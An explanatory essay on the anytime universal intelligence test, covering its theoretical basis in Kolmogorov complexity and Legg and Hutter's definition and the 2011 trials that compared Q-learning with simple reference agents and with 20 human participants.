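# The first trials of the anytime universal intelligence test, on Q-learning and on humans

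## The theory: how the anytime test is meant to measure intelligence

The anytime universal intelligence test is a proposed way to measure the intelligence of any agent, whether human, animal or machine, on a single scale. *Measuring universal intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, 2010) sets out the design. The examinee acts in a series of small artificial worlds, rather than answering questions, and its score is the average reward it collects there. A computer generates the worlds and ranks them by complexity. A news report from January 2011, *On the hunt for universal intelligence*, introduced the test as a first step towards measuring a human, an animal, a machine or an extraterrestrial by one method. Two trials followed that year. *Evaluating a reinforcement learning algorithm with a general intelligence test* (Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, 2011) reports a trial of a simplified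 version on Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm, and on three simple reference agents. *Comparing humans and AI agents* (Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues, 2011) reports a trial of a short version on 20 people and on Q-learning, and found no significant difference between them. Before these trials, nobody had turned this body of theory into a real test and given it to both machines and people.

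### Agents, environments and rewards

An agent is anything that chooses actions. An environment takes each action and returns an observation (what the agent perceives next) and a numerical reward. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as it can. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe give the example of a chimpanzee with three buttons and a ball that appears in one of three cells. If the chimpanzee presses the button that matches the ball's cell, it gets a banana. This set-up suits a test meant to work on any species or program because nobody has to explain the task. Animal psychologists condition their subjects in much the same way.

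Reinforcement learning is the branch of AI that studies how agents learn from rewards, and Q-learning is one of its best-known algorithms. It keeps a table with one number, Q, for every pair of situation and action, and each number estimates how much reward will follow from taking that action in that situation. After each action the algorithm corrects the entry it has just used:

Q ← Q + α(r + γ max Q′ − Q)

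Here r is the reward just received, and max Q′ is the highest table entry for the agent's new situation. The discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, sets how much later rewards count; at 0, only the next reward counts. The bracketed term is the difference between the old estimate and a better-informed one, and the learning rate α, above 0 and at most 1, sets how much of that difference is added to the old estimate. Suppose an entry is 0.2, the reward is 1, the best next entry is 0.4, and α and γ are both 0.5. The better-informed estimate is 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 1.2, the difference is 1, and the entry rises to 0.2 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.7.

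Q-learning does not build a model of its environment. In his master's thesis, *Análisis de primeros prototipos de tests de inteligencia universales*, Insa Cabrera (2011) says this lets the algorithm compare actions without knowing how the environment works, but also makes it generalise poorly.

### Complexity and the universal distribution

In the theory, a computer generates the test's environments. If an examiner picked them by hand, the choice would reflect the examiner's idea of a good problem, and designers could tune their programs to the list. The theory ranks the environments by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. Insa Cabrera illustrates this measure with ordinary language. A string that repeats "az" thirty times is 60 characters long, but "az 30 times" describes it in 11. A much shorter string of jumbled letters may have no description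 that brief, which would make it more complex.

No procedure can compute Kolmogorov complexity exactly. Finding a program that prints a string shows only that the string's complexity is no greater than the program's length. A shorter program might exist, and there is no general way to tell whether a candidate that is still running will ever finish.

The universal distribution makes simpler objects more probable. It gives an object x the weight 2^(−K(x)), where K(x) is the Kolmogorov complexity of x in bits, so each extra bit halves the weight. This formalizes Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data.

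Program length depends on the programming language, or reference machine. Any universal machine can imitate any other using a translation program, so switching machines changes K by at most a constant that does not depend on the object. This constant hardly matters for long strings, but it can matter a great deal for short strings and small environments.

Hernández-Orallo had already used these ideas in the late 1990s for the C-test, a set of letter series of graded complexity. One of the easier items is a, d, g, j, and the answer is m. People's scores on the C-test correlated strongly with their scores on a conventional IQ test. But in 2003 Sanghi and Dowe showed that a fairly simple program could do reasonably well on IQ tests. Completing a series also requires no planning, because the examinee's answers don't affect what comes next.

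### Legg and Hutter's definition

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, moved from series to environments. They took intelligence to be the ability to achieve goals in many different environments, and wrote this as a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. The sum runs over all computable environments in which the total reward never exceeds 1. Success in any environment raises the score, with simpler environments counting more.

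Under this measure, Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, rates very low because it gets high rewards in one complex environment with a tiny weight and almost none elsewhere. A crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward, similar to Q-learning, rates above both Deep Blue and an agent acting at random. AIXI rates highest. It is a theoretical agent that always takes the action with the highest expected reward, averaged over all computable environments with these same weights. Nobody can build it, because it too requires K. Legg and Hutter were unsure how people would rate. They observed that the human brain is specialised for the human senses, and that a person might not rate much higher than some learning algorithms, but this could only be settled by experiment.

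They also made clear that theirs was a definition, not a practical test. The sum covers infinitely many environments, the agent interacts with each one forever, and K is uncomputable. Using a finite sample of environments, capping the number of steps and approximating K would not solve all of these problems.

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe argue that it would not, because a few very simple environments would hold most of the weight. If environments of one bit hold half the weight, those of two bits a quarter, and so on, then the environments of four bits or fewer, roughly 16 in all, hold 15/16 of it. In their slides, *Measuring universal intelligence* (2010), they calculate that the 256 environments of complexity 8 or less hold 99.6%. Many environments this small are trivial, and some return the same observation and reward forever. An agent's score would therefore depend almost entirely on environments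 with little or nothing to learn, and the choice of reference machine would determine which environments those are.

Using only complex environments doesn't solve the problem either, because a complex environment can still be easy. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe describe an environment with two possible actions in which only one exact sequence of moves leads to the complex part, and every other sequence leads somewhere simple. If the sequence is 20 moves long, an agent acting at random has less than one chance in a million of finding it, so the environment is easy in practice despite its complexity. Low complexity does guarantee an easy environment, but any test that ranks its exercises by program length has this problem with the complex ones.

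### The trouble with the reference machine

Legg and Hutter conceded that changing the reference machine could change the ranking of agents, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the machine was simple. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed that the effect can be large when nothing restricts the choice of machine. It concluded that the measure is entirely subjective, although Hutter had helped write the original definition.

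Leike and Hutter proved that AIXI, the supposedly perfect agent, can score close to 0 when the reference machine is not the one it was built for. They constructed an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to a reward of 0 for ever and any other first action leads to a reward of 1 for ever, then chose a new reference machine that gives this environment nearly all the weight. On this machine, an agent that begins differently from AIXI scores close to 1. They also proved that for any computable way of behaving, including doing nothing at all, some reference machine gives a score very close to the maximum.

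These machines are plainly contrived, and Leike and Hutter say that we should regard them as unnatural. But nobody has a satisfactory account of what a natural machine would be. One could require that a reference machine be able to imitate it with a short program, but then somebody has to choose the reference machine. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), did not solve this problem. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the appeal to Occam's razor that motivates the weights.

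In a practical test, the examiner uses one particular generator of environments, and the scores are relative to it. The examiner has to run the test to find out whether a reasonable generator produces a reasonable ranking.

### The repairs of 2010

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe kept the core of the definition, performance across environments drawn by complexity, and rebuilt most of the rest.

**A computable complexity.** In place of K they use a measure called Ktmax, which adds a charge for slowness to the length of the program:

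Ktmax(μ, n) = min { length of p + log(slowest response of p within n interactions) }

The minimum runs over all programs p that generate the environment μ. Response time means the number of computing steps, so the result does not depend on hardware speed. With logarithms to base 2, a 20-bit program whose slowest response takes 1,024 steps has a value of 30. The limit n makes the measure computable. It also lets the test include environments whose responses keep getting slower, such as one whose output at step i depends on whether i is prime. Without the limit, such environments would have infinite complexity. Because slow environments count as complex, the sample seldom includes them, and the examinee does not have to wait long for responses.

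**Reward-sensitive environments.** An environment in which the agent's actions never affect its reward cannot be used to distinguish a clever agent from a dull one. The 2010 design therefore includes an environment only if, after any sequence of actions, there are still two ways of continuing, each at most n actions long, that yield different total rewards. An agent can still make permanent mistakes, such as going through a door and never being able to return, but its later actions must still be able to affect its reward. Draughts fails this condition because a player can reach positions in which every move loses. Scoring a loss after 45 moves higher than a loss after 25 would fix this.

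The condition happens to exclude the environment in Leike and Hutter's proof, where only the first action affects the rewards. But an environment in which later actions changed the reward by a thousandth would satisfy the condition and cause nearly the same problem.

In Legg and Hutter's scheme rewards are never negative, so even a random agent accumulates a score. The 2010 design requires balanced environments, in which rewards range from −1 to 1 and a random agent's expected reward is 0. In an example that Hernández-Orallo and Dowe work through, a white ball and a black ball lie in two of three cells, with four equally likely arrangements, and the agent presses one of three buttons. It gets 1 for the white ball's cell, −1 for the black ball's and 0 for the empty one. Always pressing the first button earns 0.5 on average, always pressing the second or the third earns −0.25, and pressing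 at random earns 0. An agent that looks for the white ball and presses its button earns 1 every time. Because 0 is the expected result of random behaviour in every environment, an examiner can add up results from different ones. For an ape, −1 can mean no fruit, 0 one piece and 1 two pieces, so a negative reward need not be a punishment.

Legg and Hutter cap an agent's total reward at 1, so the average reward per action shrinks to 0 for every agent as the number of actions grows. The anytime test removes the cap, so it can use the mean reward per action as the score in an environment. But in a timed test, an agent could exploit this score by acting at random until it got lucky and then stopping. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe prevent this by counting fewer of the agent's rewards if it stops early. If its last action comes halfway through the period, only the first half of its rewards count.

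### The anytime algorithm

These repairs leave open how complex the environments should be and how long each should last. A setting that suits a person would be too hard for a worm and too slow for a fast program. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe reject choosing the settings to suit each examinee, because the scores would no longer be comparable. Their procedure finds the right level automatically, as computerised adaptive tests do for people. They call the test "anytime" because the examiner can stop it at any moment and still get an estimate, which improves the longer the test runs.

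The procedure, Definition 18 in their paper, keeps track of a complexity level ξ, which starts at 1, and a time allowance τ, which starts at 1 microsecond. Each round then goes like this:

1. The program picks a balanced, reward-sensitive environment that it has not used before, with complexity between ξ − 1 and ξ. If none is left, it raises ξ by 1 and looks again.
2. The agent acts in the environment until τ runs out, and the program records the average reward.
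3. The program changes the complexity level by ξ × reward / 2.
4. It lengthens τ by half, and the next round begins.

When the test stops, the score is the sum of the recorded rewards divided by the number of environments used.

At ξ = 4, a reward of 0.5 raises the level by 4 × 0.5 / 2 = 1, to 5. A reward of −0.5 lowers it to 3. The step grows with the size of the reward to discourage one kind of cheating. If even a slight failure sent the agent down a level, it could score nearly 1 on an easy environment, then just below 0 on a harder one, and return to the easy ones with an average near 0.5. Under the actual rule, an agent that earns 1 at level 4 moves up to 6. To get back to 4 in a single round, it must take a reward of about −0.67, which lowers its average over the two rounds to about 0.17.

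The final score is the mean of the agent's rewards and ignores the level reached, so an agent that earns 0.3 in difficult environments gets the same score as one that earns 0.3 in easy ones. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe defend this with the hypothesis that large environments contain many simple patterns, so that a capable agent keeps earning more than 0 however high ξ rises. They note that this still needs to be confirmed for Ktmax. If an agent's rewards instead fell to 0 as complexity rose, the procedure would keep moving the agent towards the level at which it earns nothing, and in a long test its mean would fall towards 0 however able it was.

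### What a person would meet

The time allowance causes a more immediate difficulty. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues estimated that a person needs about 4 seconds per action, so their short test of 350 steps would take about 1,400 seconds, or 23 minutes. The figures below come from applying the rules of Definition 18 to such a person for that long, not from the 2010 paper.

| Round | Length of round | Total time used | Actions possible |
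|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 microsecond | 1 microsecond | 0 |
| 20 | 2.2 milliseconds | 6.6 milliseconds | 0 |
| 30 | 0.13 seconds | 0.38 seconds | 0 |
| 38 | 3.3 seconds | 9.8 seconds | 0 |
| 39 | 4.9 seconds | 14.7 seconds | 1 |
| 45 | 56 seconds | 168 seconds | 13 |
| 50 | 425 seconds | 1,275 seconds | 106 |

The person completes about 50 environments, and the first 38 end before the person can act. Those 38 take less than ten seconds altogether, but each counts as a 0 in the average. Even with the maximum reward in all twelve remaining environments, the person would score only 12/50, or 0.24. A program that acts within a microsecond does not have this limit. The person also misses the easy environments. If there are about 16 environments up to complexity 4 and the number doubles with each further bit, the person first acts at a complexity of about 6.

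Hernández-Orallo and Dowe knew that slow agents would score zeros at the start. One of their two replies is that an examiner who knows something about the examinee can easily change the starting values. Starting τ at 4 seconds solves the problem, because the person then completes twelve environments in 1,030 seconds and can act in all of them. But unless every examinee starts from the same value, this change brings back some of the tailoring that the procedure was supposed to make unnecessary.

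The other reply, that speed matters less the longer the test runs, is true, but the effect is very slow because each new environment lasts 50% longer than the one before. With the original starting value, the person would have to continue for about a year and a half before as many environments had allowed an action as had not.

Definition 19 avoids this problem more cleanly by ignoring time and counting steps instead of seconds, which Definition 18 uses. The first environment lasts one step, and the number of steps grows by half, rounded up, after each environment. A person with 350 actions available would complete eleven environments, none of them empty. But a slow agent takes far longer to test this way than a fast one. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe propose using both versions on an unknown agent, since a poor score on the timed version and a good score on the untimed one would suggest that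 the agent is slow but intelligent. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues also left out speed when they compared people with Q-learning, but they dropped the adaptive procedure too and gave every examinee the same fixed number of steps.

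## The experiment with algorithms: Q-learning and three reference agents

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe set out the properties a test environment should have but did not specify which environments to use. Hernández-Orallo (2010), in *A (hopefully) Unbiased Universal Environment Class for Measuring Intelligence*, proposed a class of them called Λ (Lambda). Insa-Cabrera and colleagues then built a much simpler version of Λ and ran Q-learning and three reference agents on it. Their main result was that Q-learning's score fell as the environments became more complex, which is what a test of this kind should show. It is less clear whether the fall reflects the difficulty of the environments or the limits of this one algorithm.

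### Λ as designed

An environment in Λ is a set of cells connected by actions. Each action leads from a cell to another cell or back to the same one, and an agent can get from any cell to any other. A square grid is one possible layout, but most layouts have no left or right. Insa-Cabrera, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues explain in *The ANYNT Project Intelligence Test Λone* (2012) that a grid would favour humans and many other animals because they have inborn abilities to navigate space.

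Two moving objects, Good and Evil, supply the rewards. Good leaves a positive reward in each cell it visits, and Evil leaves a negative one. These rewards halve at every step, and the agent collects whatever reward is in the cell it enters. Good and Evil start in different cells chosen at random and follow the same program, though they may make different moves. Neither has an advantage, so an agent acting at random should score 0 on average.

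Some starting positions could still leave the agent able to meet Evil but never Good. Insa Cabrera gives the example of a ring of cells in which Good and Evil step one way unless the agent shares a cell with one of them, in which case they step the other way. The design therefore swaps Good and Evil at random intervals.

Any program can control Good and Evil. Hernandez-Orallo proposed writing the program as a Markov algorithm, a list of rules that each replace one piece of text with another. The computer repeatedly applies the first rule that fits, until none does. For example, these three rules turn the binary number 101 into five strokes: replace "|0" with "0||", replace "1" with "0|", and delete "0". Markov algorithms are Turing-complete, meaning they can carry out any computation.

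This allows for environments that respond to the agent in complicated ways. In one that Insa Cabrera works through, Good and Evil move three cells left and three cells right along a row, but stop rather than enter the cell of a third object. That object stays still until the agent enters its cell, then moves away. The agent can chase it to a place where it traps Evil in one cell while Good keeps moving freely. To do well, an agent would have to work out how the objects affect one another and use that.

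### What the 2011 program contained

In the trial, Good and Evil each repeated the same fixed sequence of actions, regardless of what the agent did.

| | Λ as designed | The 2011 trial |
|---|---|---|
| Layout of cells | Written by a Markov algorithm, any size | Drawn at random, 2 to 9 cells |
| Good and Evil | Any program, able to react | One random action sequence, repeated |
| Other objects | Any number | None in the main runs |
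| Rewards | A fading trail | Only on sharing a cell with Good or Evil |
| What the agent observes | Partial view suggested | Everything except the rewards |

The trial also left out the anytime algorithm, which adjusts complexity and time to the examinee, so it tried only some parts of the anytime test. Every exercise lasted 10,000 steps, however well or badly the agent was doing. Λ is the class of environments. Λone, which is easily confused with it, is a prototype test of seven exercises that the same group built from the simplified class and gave to people; the trial on algorithms did not use it. The anYnt project's *Anytime Universal Intelligence* page dates the paper on people to August 2011 and the paper on algorithms to November, but Insa Cabrera's thesis presents the trial on algorithms as the first step.

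The environments came from a random generator. It picks the number of cells with a probability that halves for each extra cell, so it would produce a two-cell space about half the time and a nine-cell space once in 255. It then connects the cells at random. To make the movement sequence, it picks one action at a time, with all actions equally likely, and has a 1 in 100 chance of stopping after each, so the average sequence is 100 actions long.

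The generator only loosely follows a universal distribution, though Insa-Cabrera and colleagues describe it that way. A sequence that repeats one action a hundred times has a very short description, so a universal distribution would give it a much higher probability than a patternless sequence of the same length. This generator makes the two equally likely. In the main runs the researchers also set the number of cells by hand, at 3, 6 or 9, and ran 100 environments of each size. Insa Cabrera acknowledges in the thesis that the program did not yet choose its environments by any distribution, adaptive or otherwise.

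### The four agents

The random agent picks any available action with equal probability. Its score should settle at 0, so it serves as a check on whether the environments are balanced.

The trivial follower looks for Good in its own cell and the neighbouring ones, and goes to the cell where it finds Good. If Good is in none of them, the follower moves at random but avoids Evil. Because it goes to the cell where Good is now, Good may have left by the time the follower arrives.

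The program gives the oracle extra information, namely the cells that Good and Evil are about to enter. If the oracle can reach Good's next cell, it goes there. Otherwise it picks the neighbouring cell with the highest reward on the next step. It looks only one step ahead, so it is not a perfect player.

Q-learning starts with much less information than the follower or the oracle. The follower is programmed to follow Good, and the oracle is also given Good's next move. Q-learning has to learn from its rewards which of the two objects is worth meeting, and it has to learn this separately for every arrangement of the objects.

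The program passes each arrangement to Q-learning as a string such as 101|000|010. Each group of three digits stands for a cell, and the digits show whether Good, Evil and the agent are in it. In this example, Good and the agent share the first cell, the second is empty, and Evil is in the third. The algorithm uses the whole string as a label for one row of its table, without interpreting the digits, so what it learns about one string does not carry over to a similar one.

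The learning rate α was 0.05 and the discount factor γ was 0.35. The researchers rescaled the rewards to run from 0 to 2 instead of −1 to 1, and set every entry in the table to 2.0 at the start. When the algorithm first tries an action and arrives in a situation whose entries are all still 2.0, a good reward changes the action's entry to 2 + 0.05 × (2 + 0.35 × 2 − 2) = 2.035. A neutral reward changes it to 1.985, and a bad one to 1.935.

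The algorithm always picks the action with the highest entry. Even a neutral result lowers the entry of the action just tried, so the algorithm explores by moving on to an action it has not used yet. But it can stop exploring too early. With these settings, a steady reward of 0.3 per step on the original scale corresponds to an entry of exactly 2.0. An action that earns slightly more than this can stay ahead of untried actions indefinitely, even if one of them is much better.

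To choose α and γ, the researchers tried 20 values of each and ran all 400 combinations on 1,000 random environments of the kinds used in the trial. They acknowledge that this made the settings optimal for these experiments. The chosen γ is low, at 0.35, so a reward one step further away counts for about a third as much, and one three steps further away for about 4%. Planning ahead was one of the reasons for moving from letter series to environments, but the best settings for Q-learning in these environments involved very little of it.

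### One environment in detail

Insa-Cabrera and colleagues first show a single environment with 8 cells and 4 actions, in which Good and Evil repeat the sequence 203210200. Each digit stands for an action, and 0 means staying put. After 10,000 steps, the average rewards were as follows.

| Agent | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Random | 0 |
| Trivial follower | about 0.5 |
| Q-learning | about 0.625 |
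| Oracle | about 0.83 |

The follower's score comes from going to Good's present cell, which works when Good stays put, as it does on at least four of every nine steps. Q-learning overtook the follower, but slowly.

The oracle scores below 1 partly because it cannot always predict where Good and Evil will go. Tracing the sequence through the published layout shows that an object with nothing in its way ends up in cell 7 after three passes, whichever of the eight cells it starts from. Good and Evil would therefore end up on the same route, but they are not allowed to share a cell, so they keep colliding. When both try to enter the same empty cell, the program picks at random which one enters.

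This example is also simpler than most environments in the main runs. Each sequence has a 1 in 100 chance of ending after each action, so fewer than one in eleven has nine actions or fewer.

### Scores and complexity

The averages over 100 environments of each size showed the same general pattern. The oracle did very well, the follower did less well, and Q-learning eventually passed the follower, though it took longer when there were more cells. The follower did relatively badly with 3 cells, which Insa Cabrera attributes to the greater chance of running into Evil in a small space.

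The researchers then compared each agent's final score with the complexity of the environment. They estimated its Kolmogorov complexity with a compression program:

K ≈ LZ(S, P) × |P|

S is a text description of the cells and their connections, P is the movement sequence, and |P| is the number of actions in P. LZ(S, P) is the length of the two texts after Lempel-Ziv compression, which replaces repeated passages with references to earlier ones. In the 8-cell example, the texts total 119 characters and compress to 60. The sequence has 9 actions, so the estimate is 60 × 9 = 540.

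Q-learning's score fell as this number rose, while the other three agents scored about the same at every level. The fall appeared among the 100 environments with 9 cells and when the researchers combined all 300 environments. Insa Cabrera's thesis adds regression lines that slope downwards, but gives no figures for the slopes.

The compressed length is a reasonable, if rough, stand-in for Kolmogorov complexity. Multiplying it by the length of the sequence is harder to justify. If one writes 203210200 twice, Good and Evil behave as before and the compressed text hardly grows, but |P| doubles from 9 to 18, so the estimate roughly doubles for the same environment. Long random sequences also compress poorly, so their length increases both factors. The researchers therefore largely plotted the length of the movement sequence.

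### Why Q-learning's score fell

The other three agents don't learn, so we can infer little about difficulty from their flat lines. Random behaviour earns 0 in any balanced environment, and the follower's and the oracle's rules work much the same way whether the sequence has 9 actions or 200. All the evidence that complexity makes an environment harder comes from Q-learning, and this algorithm in particular would struggle for at least two reasons.

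One factor is the size of Q-learning's table, which needs a separate row for each possible placement of Good, Evil and the agent. With n cells, Good can be in any of them, Evil in any of the remaining n − 1, and the agent in any of the n, so there are 18 placements with 3 cells and 648 with 9.

| Cells | Placements | Average visits to each in 10,000 steps | Placements with the other three agents present |
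|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 18 | 556 | 486 |
| 6 | 180 | 56 | 38,880 |
| 9 | 648 | 15 | 472,392 |

Each row also has an entry for every action. With only two actions, a nine-cell space has 1,296 entries, and the algorithm updates each of them fewer than eight times on average. At a learning rate of 0.05, it takes 14 updates to close half the gap between an entry and its correct value. The algorithm is better off than these averages suggest, because its visits are unevenly spread and a short sequence takes Good and Evil through only a fraction of the possible placements, but its position worsens as the sequence gets longer.

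The last column of the table comes from a further experiment in the thesis, in which Insa Cabrera put all four agents into the same space together. They did not have to share rewards, and Good and Evil went on repeating their sequence, so the task was the same as before. The follower and the oracle scored as they had alone, but Q-learning did worse. Its strings now included the positions of three other agents, and it had no way to find out that these were irrelevant. Insa Cabrera observes that this made the environments much more complex for Q-learning than they were. Q-learning's score can evidently fall a good deal without a matching increase in the difficulty of the task.

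The other reason is that the strings show where Good and Evil are but leave out how far they have got in their sequence, which the algorithm also needs. In the 8-cell example, Good can be in cell 7 and Evil in cell 2 for three steps in a row at the end of a pass. If the agent is also in cell 7 and stays there, it earns 1 on each of the next two steps, but then Good leaves for cell 8, Evil arrives, and the agent gets −1. An agent that counted the steps would stay twice and then move on with Good. Q-learning has one row for all three moments, so it cannot tell them apart.

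In a sequence of 100 random actions, the same placement can come up at many points, each followed by a different move. Practice would not overcome this, because even the best possible table has only one preferred action for each placement. Adding the position in the sequence to the strings would solve the problem, but with 9 cells and 100 actions the table would then have up to 64,800 rows, far more than the number of steps in the exercise.

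Longer sequences would probably still be harder for other learners, since there is more to find out. But a program that remembered recent moves could recognise a repeating pattern, and a sequence of 100 actions repeats 100 times in 10,000 steps, so its score might hardly fall. The researchers would have had to run a learner of this kind on the same 300 environments to separate the difficulty of the environments from the weaknesses of Q-learning.

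### How far the claims hold

Insa-Cabrera and colleagues concluded that a general approach to evaluating AI is feasible. They contrasted it with AI competitions, where the winners are often the teams that spent the most time adapting their programs to the tasks. Even the "polyathlon", the broadest event in the reinforcement learning competition of the time, used problems that people had selected. The researchers wrote that they had not designed any part of their own test to suit a particular type of learner.

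Tuning Q-learning by trying 400 combinations of settings on the same kinds of environment as in the test is just the sort of adaptation that they criticise in competitions. It probably did not cause the fall in Q-learning's score, since the same settings applied at every level of complexity. But it weakens the comparison with the follower, and it means that the scores show what Q-learning can do after preparation for this test, not how well it copes with unfamiliar kinds of environment.

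The environments also favoured Q-learning. They offered full visibility and a small, fixed number of placements, which an algorithm with a table needs. In 2012 Insa-Cabrera and colleagues acknowledged that Q-learning benefited from the limited number of possible situations, which resulted from the simplified environments having few objects that did not react. They had made these choices deliberately, to keep things simple and to be able to calculate the complexity.

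The evidence for the narrower claim is stronger. A computer can generate many such environments without anyone designing each task, the random agent scores 0 as the theory requires, and at least one learning algorithm does worse when the movement sequences are longer. But a test of intelligence also has to rank different learners sensibly, and a trial with one learner cannot show whether it does. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues planned to connect their program to RL-Glue, a standard interface that would have let them test many existing algorithms. One of the first they had in mind was a working approximation of AIXI, which builds a model of its environment from past observations and so does not depend on a table of placements.

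## The experiment with people: 20 humans and Q-learning on the same test

The researchers planned the comparison with people as their second experiment, but Insa-Cabrera and colleagues presented it first, in August 2011, three months before the trial on algorithms. Q-learning scored slightly higher than the 20 university staff and doctoral students who took the test, but the gap was small enough to be due to chance.

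### The test and what people saw

The test, Λone, has seven exercises, one for each number of cells from 3 to 9. An exercise with n cells lasts 10 × (n − 1) steps, so the first has 20 steps, the last has 80, and the whole test has 350. It takes a person a little over 20 minutes. As in the trial on algorithms, Good and Evil repeat a random sequence of actions, but the sequences average n actions instead of 100. A sequence of average length repeats about seven times in the smallest exercise and nine times in the largest. The repetition was meant to leave time to detect the pattern and then use it.

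Each of the 20 people got a different set of seven exercises, and Q-learning did all 20 sets. It faced the same layouts and movements of Good and Evil as each person, but they were tested separately and never interacted. Q-learning started every exercise from scratch, while people kept what they had learned. The participants were 20 to 50 years old and came from a single university department. Insa Cabrera expected their intellectual abilities to be above average, which makes the choice of people less likely to explain the result.

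Before starting, the participants read that they should collect as many positive rewards as possible, that speed did not count, and which symbol stood for them. They had to discover Good and Evil for themselves. The cells were coloured squares, with thick borders around those the person could move to. Good and Evil were neutral symbols, such as a star and a diamond, because a skull and crossbones for Evil would have given people a hint that Q-learning did not get. After each move, the person saw an upward arrow in a green circle for a positive reward, a downward arrow in a red circle for a negative one, or a small square in a grey circle for a neutral one.

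Insa Cabrera explains that the researchers avoided ticks and crosses because a move that earns a bad reward can still be the best one if it brings the person closer to good rewards. They also left out a running total because a low one might discourage one person and spur on another, so the scores would partly reflect personality.

Afterwards the participants filled in a questionnaire. Most had found the test motivating but rather hard. Most had not understood how the exercises worked until about halfway through, and had acted largely at random before then. The great majority discovered Good and Evil and realised that each followed a pattern, but they found the patterns difficult to memorise. Nobody noticed that Good and Evil behaved in the same way. People generally approved of the interface, except for the cell colours, which were unrelated to the rewards and distracted them from working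 out what the rewards depended on.

### The scores

Q-learning's mean reward was 0.259 (standard deviation 0.122), and the humans' was 0.237 (standard deviation 0.150). Both did clearly better than chance but scored far below the maximum of 1.

Insa-Cabrera and colleagues tested the difference between people and Q-learning with a repeated-measures analysis of variance, which compares the gap between the two with the variation that chance would produce. The difference was not significant (F(1,19) = 0.461, P = .506). If there were no real difference, a gap at least this large would still turn up about half the time. The number of cells had no significant effect either (F(6,114) = 0.401, P = .877), and the gap between people and Q-learning did not change significantly with the number of cells (F(6,114) = 0.693, P = .656).

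Reward tended to fall as complexity rose, for both Q-learning and people. The researchers measured complexity here as LZ(P), the compressed length of the movement sequence. In the trial on algorithms, they had also included the layout of the cells and multiplied by the length of the sequence. A sequence of 26 actions, for example, compresses to a length of 19. Since compression saves little on sequences that average three to nine actions, this measure also largely follows length. The correlation between complexity and reward was −.444 for Q-learning and −.257 for people, both statistically significant. Squaring these figures shows that about 20% of the variation in reward is associated with complexity for Q-learning, and about 7% for people.

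The correlations within each size of space were as follows, with 20 exercises per agent in every row.

| Cells | Steps | People | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | −.474 | −.612 |
| 4 | 30 | −.134 | −.538 |
| 5 | 40 | −.367 | −.526 |
| 6 | 50 | −.515 | −.403 |
| 7 | 60 | −.282 | −.442 |
| 8 | 70 | −.189 | −.387 |
| 9 | 80 | −.146 | −.465 |

All seven correlations are significant for Q-learning, but for people only those at 3 and 6 cells are. The researchers suggested that this may be because people carry over what they learn between exercises, but said they would need more data to tell. Even the overall difference between −.444 and −.257 could be due to chance, since a simple comparison that treats the two sets of scores as independent gives a P of about .08.

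### How large a difference the data allow

With only 20 pairs of scores, the researchers could have missed a real difference between people and Q-learning, so the non-significant result does not show that they are equally good at the test. A confidence interval would indicate how large the difference could be. The paper does not report one, but its figures are enough to calculate it roughly.

When there are only two agents to compare, F is the square of the t statistic, so t = √0.461 = 0.679. The difference between the means is 0.259 − 0.237 = 0.022, which makes the standard error 0.022 / 0.679 = 0.0324. With 19 degrees of freedom, a 95% interval extends 2.093 standard errors in each direction:

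0.022 ± 2.093 × 0.0324 ≈ −0.05 to +0.09

Q-learning could be ahead by as much as 0.09, or people by as much as 0.05. The limit on the human lead matters more because the researchers expected people to win comfortably. A lead of 0.05 is only about a fifth of the people's mean score, and the data fit poorly with a larger human lead.

Insa-Cabrera and colleagues wondered whether their sample was too small. More exercises of the same kind would narrow the interval but would probably not reveal a large human lead. A different test, with longer or more complex exercises, might reveal one.

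### Why this counts against the test

The anytime test is supposed to place very different agents on one scale. The researchers did not consider Q-learning very intelligent, and it was not the best algorithm available at the time. They concluded that the scores did not represent the real difference in intelligence between humans and Q-learning, and that the test was probably not general enough. Insa Cabrera's thesis concludes that the test in its current state fails as a measure of universal intelligence. A few months later, *On the influence of intelligence in (social) intelligence testing environments* (Insa-Cabrera, Benacloch-Ayuso and Hernández-Orallo, 2012) reported that the test could evaluate different kinds of agents but "fails at placing them on the same scale".

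This argument assumes that people are more intelligent than Q-learning, which seems inconsistent with a project meant to stop using humans as the standard. If researchers reject every test that humans don't win, their tests can only confirm what they already believe. Legg and Hutter had also thought such a result possible under their definition.

But some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, because nobody has a list of correct intelligence scores to check a new test against. The test has to be tried first on cases where the order is hardly in dispute. Comparing university researchers with a program that cannot apply what it learns about one arrangement of objects to a similar one is about as clear a case as there is. The test's designers accepted this reasoning. They wrote in The Conversation's *Mammals, machines and mind games. Who's the smartest?* that algorithms had beaten humans on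 some instances of the test, and they took this as proof that such tests are falsifiable.

*IQ tests are not for machines, yet* (Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, 2012) describes a similar case from 2003, in which an undergraduate project of about 960 lines of code scored above the human average of 100 on some IQ tests. The program could also do slightly better than people on the C-test, Hernández-Orallo's letter series, even though people's scores on that test had matched their IQ scores well. A test can evidently rank the members of one population sensibly and still fail to compare two populations. The fall in Q-learning's score with complexity, which appeared in both trials, is therefore only weak evidence that Λone works as a common scale.

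Monash University's press release, *Keeping tabs on Skynet* (2011), described the results more gently. It said Q-learning had "scored competitively" and reported Dowe's view that the initial results were ambiguous. The scores make a large human lead unlikely, but the reason for them is much less clear.

### Explanations that the scores can test

The researchers offered several explanations in 2011 and 2012. Most concern conditions that were the same in every exercise, such as Q-learning's settings or the absence of noise, so the scores cannot show whether changing them would have made a difference. The complexity of the movement sequences and the number of cells did vary, but the number of cells rose with each exercise, along with the number of steps, so its effect cannot be separated from that of practice.

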